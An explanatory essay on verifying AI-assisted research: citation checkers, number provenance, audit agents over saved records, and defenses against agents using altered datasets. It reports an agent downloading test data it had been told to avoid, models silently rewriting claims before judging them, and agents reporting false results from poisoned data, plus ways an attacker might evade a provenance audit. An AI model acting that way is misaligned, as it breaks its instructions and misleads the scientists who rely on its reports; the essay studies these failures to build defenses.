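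The ranking also depends on what counts as a hallucination. Some checkers flag any wrong detail, such as the wrong conference for a real paper, while others flag only works that don't exist. Someone choosing a research topic can mostly ignore wrong conferences, because they can still read the paper.

In February 2026, *GhostCite* found much worse performance. Thirteen models with access to online search judged 100 references, half of them invalid, and were right only 38% of the time on average. That is worse than chance, possibly because unusable answers counted as wrong. The only model that beat chance flagged all 50 invalid references, but also 44 of the 50 valid ones.

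False alarms are a serious problem for a journal or an audit of millions of papers, but a minor one for a scientist checking a single proposal. If the proposal has 50 sound references, a checker that wrongly flags 3.7% of them would raise about two false alarms, and one that wrongly flags 16.1% would raise about eight. The scientist can look those up in a few minutes. Giving the checker the original reference file instead of a PDF also avoids the kind of extraction error that ruined İlter's first audit. Three of the five checkers that Badalova and Mayr compared accept such files.

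### Whether the source supports the claim

A 2011 study of 220 published projects found that researchers had held an average of 8.4 focus groups per project, with a range of 1 to 96. It didn't recommend a number. When the same researchers later examined 205 articles that cited the study, they found that about half had presented descriptive findings like these as recommendations. *How Are Citations Wrong* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these citations as an example of a real miscitation.

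Liu and colleagues tested whether language models can detect such errors. They assembled 1,453 pairs, each with a citing sentence and a passage from the cited paper. In 504 pairs, the passage supported the sentence. In the others, people had distorted the sentence, for instance by changing a number, or the passage was unrelated to the claim. Eight models, including some from autumn 2026, had to label each citation as correct or as one of nine types of error.

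When scored only on telling correct citations from incorrect ones, the models reportedly got between 90% and 97%. The true figures are probably lower. Each score is the average of a model's scores on correct and incorrect citations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got only 0.78 on correct citations, so its average could be at most 0.89, but the reported average is 0.92.

The models were much worse at naming the type of error, with a best average score of 60%. They easily recognized passages that had nothing to do with the claim, but had more trouble when the citing sentence turned a specific finding into a general one (0.28 to 0.53) or when the passage supported only half of the claim (0.19 to 0.43). A model with a low score may still have rejected the citation, but under the wrong label. But these are the errors that a scientist most needs explained. If the zebrafish researcher reads "This was true only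 in cultured cells," she can see what is wrong with her project, but if she reads only "unsupported," she might just look for another citation.

The models' written reasoning showed that they also sometimes silently corrected a wrong name or an odd technical term in a sentence and then judged the corrected version. A checker that does this could miss a wrong gene or species in a biology paper.

The test also left out the hardest part of the job, which is finding the relevant passage in a whole paper that may be behind a paywall. Liu and colleagues gave the models that passage. The errors in the test were mostly artificial, and nearly all the material came from machine learning. The results show that current models are good at comparing a sentence with a passage, but not how often they would be right if they received only the claim and a 20-page paper.

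ScientistOne doesn't solve this problem either. Its verifier uses a model to check whether the cited paper's abstract supports the claim, but an abstract often omits the dose, the species or the size of the effect. The audit of 75 papers tested only whether references existed, and Meng and colleagues say that checking citation support remains an open problem.

### Whether a number came from the right experiment

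When an AI system has run the experiments itself, its files should contain the evidence for the numbers it reports. ScientistOne tags each number with a line in its log, and software found that 627 of 639 numbers (98.1%) matched the tagged line to within 5%. A matching line could still record a different experiment from the one described in the sentence that cites it.

*Beyond fabrication* found that most of the unsupported numbers in agents' papers are real values from the wrong experiment. Simply searching for the number anywhere in the agent's files is almost useless against these errors, because it would have accepted 87% to 95% of them. The researchers therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number with the description of each possible source. It repeats the comparison with slightly different numbers, because a match is weak evidence if a made-up number would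 have matched just as well.

Of 85 numbers that the checker confirmed and people also traced by hand, 78 (92%) came from the right place. But the checker confirmed only about 23% of all the numbers it examined. People could trace 57% of the unconfirmed numbers in one sample and 72% in another, so anyone who treated "not verified" as "false" would reject more sound numbers than bad ones. A language model given the same evidence confirmed more of the sound numbers, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

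A correct number can also come from a method that the paper doesn't describe. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) test ReAgent, which first compares a paper's claims with its code and then runs the code. They started with 188 projects by AI agents and had to drop 92, mostly because the data or trained models were no longer available. They found by hand that the code didn't match the description in 28 of the remaining 96.

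ReAgent caught 23 of those 28, but its reported accuracy implies that it also flagged 16 of the 68 sound projects. Running the code reproduced the reported results in 33 projects, but in eight of these the code didn't do what the paper described. ReAgent caught seven of the eight by comparing the text with the code. For anyone planning to build on a method, this kind of mismatch is worse than a result that fails to reproduce, because the successful rerun seems to confirm the wrong explanation.

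A checker needs a third result besides "pass" and "fail". ReAgent got a lower score than the one reported in the paper it was checking, but the file that should have contained the trained model was a web page. ReAgent therefore recorded the check as blocked, neither confirming nor refuting the paper's claim.

### Audit agents and the records they need

*DiscoveryAgent*, a November 2026 paper on a research system of the same name, tests agents that audit a study from outside. The system saves every query, result and version of its code at each stage. A scientist can ask an audit agent where a claim came from, have it rerun an analysis, or return the study to an earlier point. During one project, an audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it had been told to avoid. The researchers went back to the last clean stage, blocked the download and continued from there.

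They also tested how well the auditors detect errors by taking 50 claims from a finished study and altering 25 to make the results look better. With the full record, the best auditor scored 0.965 on F1, which combines the share of altered claims it caught with the share of its flags that were right. With only the report, it scored 0.268, so it must have missed most of the altered claims. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67.

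Auditors did less well with the records of Kosmos and of an ordinary coding agent, even when those records contained the evidence. For example, one Kosmos report was altered to give the coverage of one kind of measurement as 58.7% instead of the true 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the data summary pointed to another file for the true figure. A complete record helps less if auditors have to piece the evidence together from separate files.

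In a small test, four human reviewers had an hour with a paper, its code, the saved record and an audit agent. They found 3.5 of the planted errors on average, while four others with only the paper and code averaged 0.25. The study's claim that audit agents help scientists find 14 times as many errors rests on this test, but four people per group is far too few to trust the exact ratio. The first group also had both the agent and the record, so the test can't separate their effects. Even with the agent's help, 19 of the 33 problems that group reported matched no planted error. Some may have been real faults in the original paper, but others were probably false alarms.

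*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* gives a better idea of how often poor records prevent a verdict. Its researchers compared claims from Xcientist, their own system, with claims from three others. They asked whether the cited source supported the idea, whether the code matched the idea, and whether the experiment supported the conclusion. The totals across three research tasks were:

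| System | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xcientist | 362 | 3 | 26 |
| Three other systems together | 344 | 14 | 172 |

The builders audited their own system, so the comparison may be biased in its favor. The most useful result is that half of the checks on the other systems ended without an answer because the records were inadequate, and only 4% found a definite mismatch. Counting both as errors would have made these systems look far less accurate than the evidence shows.

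### Whether the data are sound

All the checks so far assume that the underlying data are genuine. After finding that research agents rarely notice altered datasets, Gyevnár and colleagues tested two defenses on the same three commercial agents. One was an instruction to act as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The other added a data-provenance audit, in which the agent asks five questions about each dataset and combines the answers into a risk rating:

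- Do credible papers cite it?
- Do other people download, recommend or use it?
- Do simple statistics reveal anything odd, such as impossible values?
- Does it agree with other datasets on the same subject?
- Could somebody have altered it to mislead?

Each arrangement had 150 runs, including a new set with neither defense:

| Outcome | No defense | Critical scientist | Critical scientist plus audit |
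|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| Agent used the altered data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False result, with or without a warning | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |

With the audit, none of the 150 runs reported a false result without a warning, compared with 16.7% of runs that had only the instruction to be critical. The true rate could still be as high as about 2%, and the runs covered just five topics. Agents kept using the altered data in 60 of the 150 runs, though just 13 of those produced a false result. All 13 carried a warning, which protects the scientist only if somebody reads it.

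Asking the agents to be critical made them more suspicious, but they analyzed the altered dataset about as often as before and then left some of the results out of their conclusions. The audit stopped many of them from using the dataset at all.

The agents' risk ratings depended most on whether a dataset agreed with others, and next on whether its statistics were odd. The agents built the ratings from their own answers, so this doesn't prove that these two questions detect alterations best. Still, it makes sense that comparing datasets would help, because someone who uploads a false dataset can write a persuasive description and inflate its download count, but can't easily change everybody else's data. The comparison is hardest to make at the start of a new research program, when there may be only one dataset on the question.

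Agents using the audit advised against genuine datasets in only three runs (2%), and each of those datasets contained real statistical anomalies. If a scientist ran all three agents and treated a dataset as suspect when any of them flagged it, detection would rise from 77.3% to 96%, though false alarms would presumably rise too. The audit is easy to adopt because it consists of written instructions that a scientist can add to an existing agent.

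An attacker who knew the five questions could try to prepare for them, for example by uploading several altered datasets that agree with one another. Gyevnár and colleagues warn that more determined attacks might require further defenses. Their test also involved deliberate alteration, so it doesn't show how well the audit would catch an honest mistake like the mislabelled controls in the tadpole study. It would have been quicker to check whether the authors had withdrawn that study.

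### Where an hour of checking saves the most

Few scientists have time to make all these checks on every source. Suppose a project will take 3,500 hours, about two years of full-time work, and reading the paper behind its main premise takes one hour. If the premise is false with probability $p$, and reading the paper would reveal this, the check saves $3{,}500p$ hours on average. It pays when

$$3{,}500p > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{3{,}500}$$

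This is about 0.03%. In Todd and colleagues' ecology sample, 7.2% of citations didn't support the claim at all. At that rate, spending the hour would save 252 hours on average.

That is too optimistic, because a lab might discover the problem early and a careful reader might miss it. But even if the lab would lose only a tenth of the 3,500 hours and the reader would catch the error only half the time, the check would save time on average when $p$ exceeds 1 in 175, or about 0.6%. That threshold is still far below 7.2%.

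It would probably pay even after an automatic check. Suppose a support checker is right 95% of the time about both good and bad citations. If 7.2% of citations are bad, the share of bad ones among those that pass is

$$\frac{0.072 \times 0.05}{0.072 \times 0.05 + 0.928 \times 0.95} \approx 0.4\%$$

That is about 1 in 250. The checker has removed most of the risk, but the remaining risk is still 14 times the original threshold of 1 in 3,500. Under the more pessimistic assumptions, it is just below the threshold of 1 in 175, so the decision would depend on how much the lab could lose. No support checker has yet shown 95% accuracy on whole papers, which is another reason to read the paper.

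By the same calculation, it isn't worth reading every reference. If a wrong background reference would take ten minutes to correct later, an hour spent reading it can't save time. For a proposal with 60 references, three of which the project depends on, a sensible plan is to run an existence checker on all 60 and read those three. An assistant could help identify them, but the scientist should make the final choice because the assistant could misunderstand the argument and pick the wrong ones.

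Checks that take longer can also be worthwhile. Repeating the key experiment on a small scale might take 100 hours, which is worthwhile if it would reliably expose a false premise and the chance of one is above 1 in 35, or about 3%. A surprising result from a single small study is often more likely than that to be false. Geneticists studied depression for years with samples that were too small, and one large early test could have saved them far more work than it required.

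How to treat an unclear verdict also depends on what the citation supports. If a checker can't verify a background claim, the claim is quite likely true, and the scientist can usually leave it for later. If it can't verify the project's main premise, somebody should find out why before the lab spends money on the project.

### What to record and what to read

Records are useful only if they describe the current version of a claim. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) discusses a claim that is edited after a person has approved it. The evidence and the approval are genuine, but they apply to the earlier wording. This happened in the zebrafish proposal when the drafting tool made the claim sound more certain. Tiltack and colleagues propose requiring new approval for any change of meaning.

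A research agent should record:

- every search it made, with the date and database, including searches that found nothing;
- the exact passage behind each citation, and whether it read the whole paper or only the abstract;
- where each dataset came from, which version it used and what it changed;
- the code, settings and run behind each number, along with the runs it discarded;
- which wording of each main claim a person approved.

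A scientist should personally read:

- the two or three papers without which there would be no reason to do the project, including their methods and any retraction notice;
- the source passage for any claim that became stronger between drafts;
- a sample of the data behind the main premise, next to an independent dataset if there is one;
- every warning or "could not verify" that concerns any of these.
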